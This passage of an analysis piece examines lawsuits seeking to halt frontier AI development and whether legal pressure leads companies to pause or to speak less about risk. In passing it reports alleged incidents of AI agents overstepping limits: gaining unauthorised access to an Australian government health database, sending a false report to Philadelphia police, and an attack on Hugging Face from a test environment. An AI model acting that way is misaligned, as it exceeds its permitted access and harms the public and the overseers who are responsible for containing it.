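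The warnings help to show that the companies knew of the danger, but not that anyone has broken the law. The plaintiffs' accounts of recent incidents better support that claim. They allege, for example, that AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. But even a judge who accepted all the allegations could order better containment and monitoring, which would fix those faults without halting development across the field. To order a halt, the judge would also have to define "more capable", which AI researchers find hard to measure.

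If the plaintiffs won in full, the court would require all five defendants to stop, a joint pause that the companies say they cannot arrange themselves. Each would know that the other four were bound too, and obeying a court would not expose them to an antitrust claim. The race would continue, though, because Microsoft and the Chinese developers are not defendants.

As of mid-November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny. The suit followed midterm elections in which Democrats, many of whom want to regulate AI, won back control of Congress (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

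### Whether lawsuits make companies stop or say less

OpenAI's September pause is the closest case to a company stopping under legal pressure. Florida had sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September the state asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that after this filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models. Bot Mutiny's summary suggests that the pause itself came after the filing. The original wording gives only the timing of the statement, so OpenAI may have paused earlier and mentioned it later because it was useful in court. The incident on government websites remains a simpler explanation for the pause than the lawsuit.

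State governments pose a greater legal threat than nonprofits because they can seek financial penalties. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, asking for penalties and an order against self-improving AI that the company cannot align with human values. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses the same law as the nonprofits but focuses on the attack on Hugging Face. It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. This case would survive even if OpenAI's leaders had never mentioned extinction. A company can protect itself from such claims only by containing its models better or by not running the tests.

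The nonprofits' suit creates a worse incentive because it discourages companies from speaking candidly about risk. Plaintiffs can generally use a company's own statements against it, but California's rules of evidence prevent them from using a safety measure taken after an accident to prove that the company was at fault. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to improve its safeguards, which is good for the public, but also to stop talking about extreme risks, which would deprive regulators, employees and investors of information.

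Silence would not fully protect a company. The plaintiffs also sued Meta, quoting a fairly mild remark by Zuckerberg about keeping control of superintelligence. US securities law also gives listed companies a strong reason to disclose known dangers, as Anthropic did in its filing. Lawyers have more control over informal statements, such as Hubinger's post, which are often the most revealing. If legal pressure makes companies quieter, it will probably affect employees' posts and interviews first.

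Anthropic's leaders showed no sign of withholding warnings by early December. Eighteen days after the nonprofits sued, Amodei published another long essay on the risks and announced that the company was delaying a training run. Eighteen days is too short a period to judge by, and outsiders cannot count the warnings that executives decided not to give.

The lawsuits may matter more for what they uncover. If one reaches the stage where both sides exchange documents, the plaintiffs can demand the emails and board papers in which executives weighed a delay against its cost.
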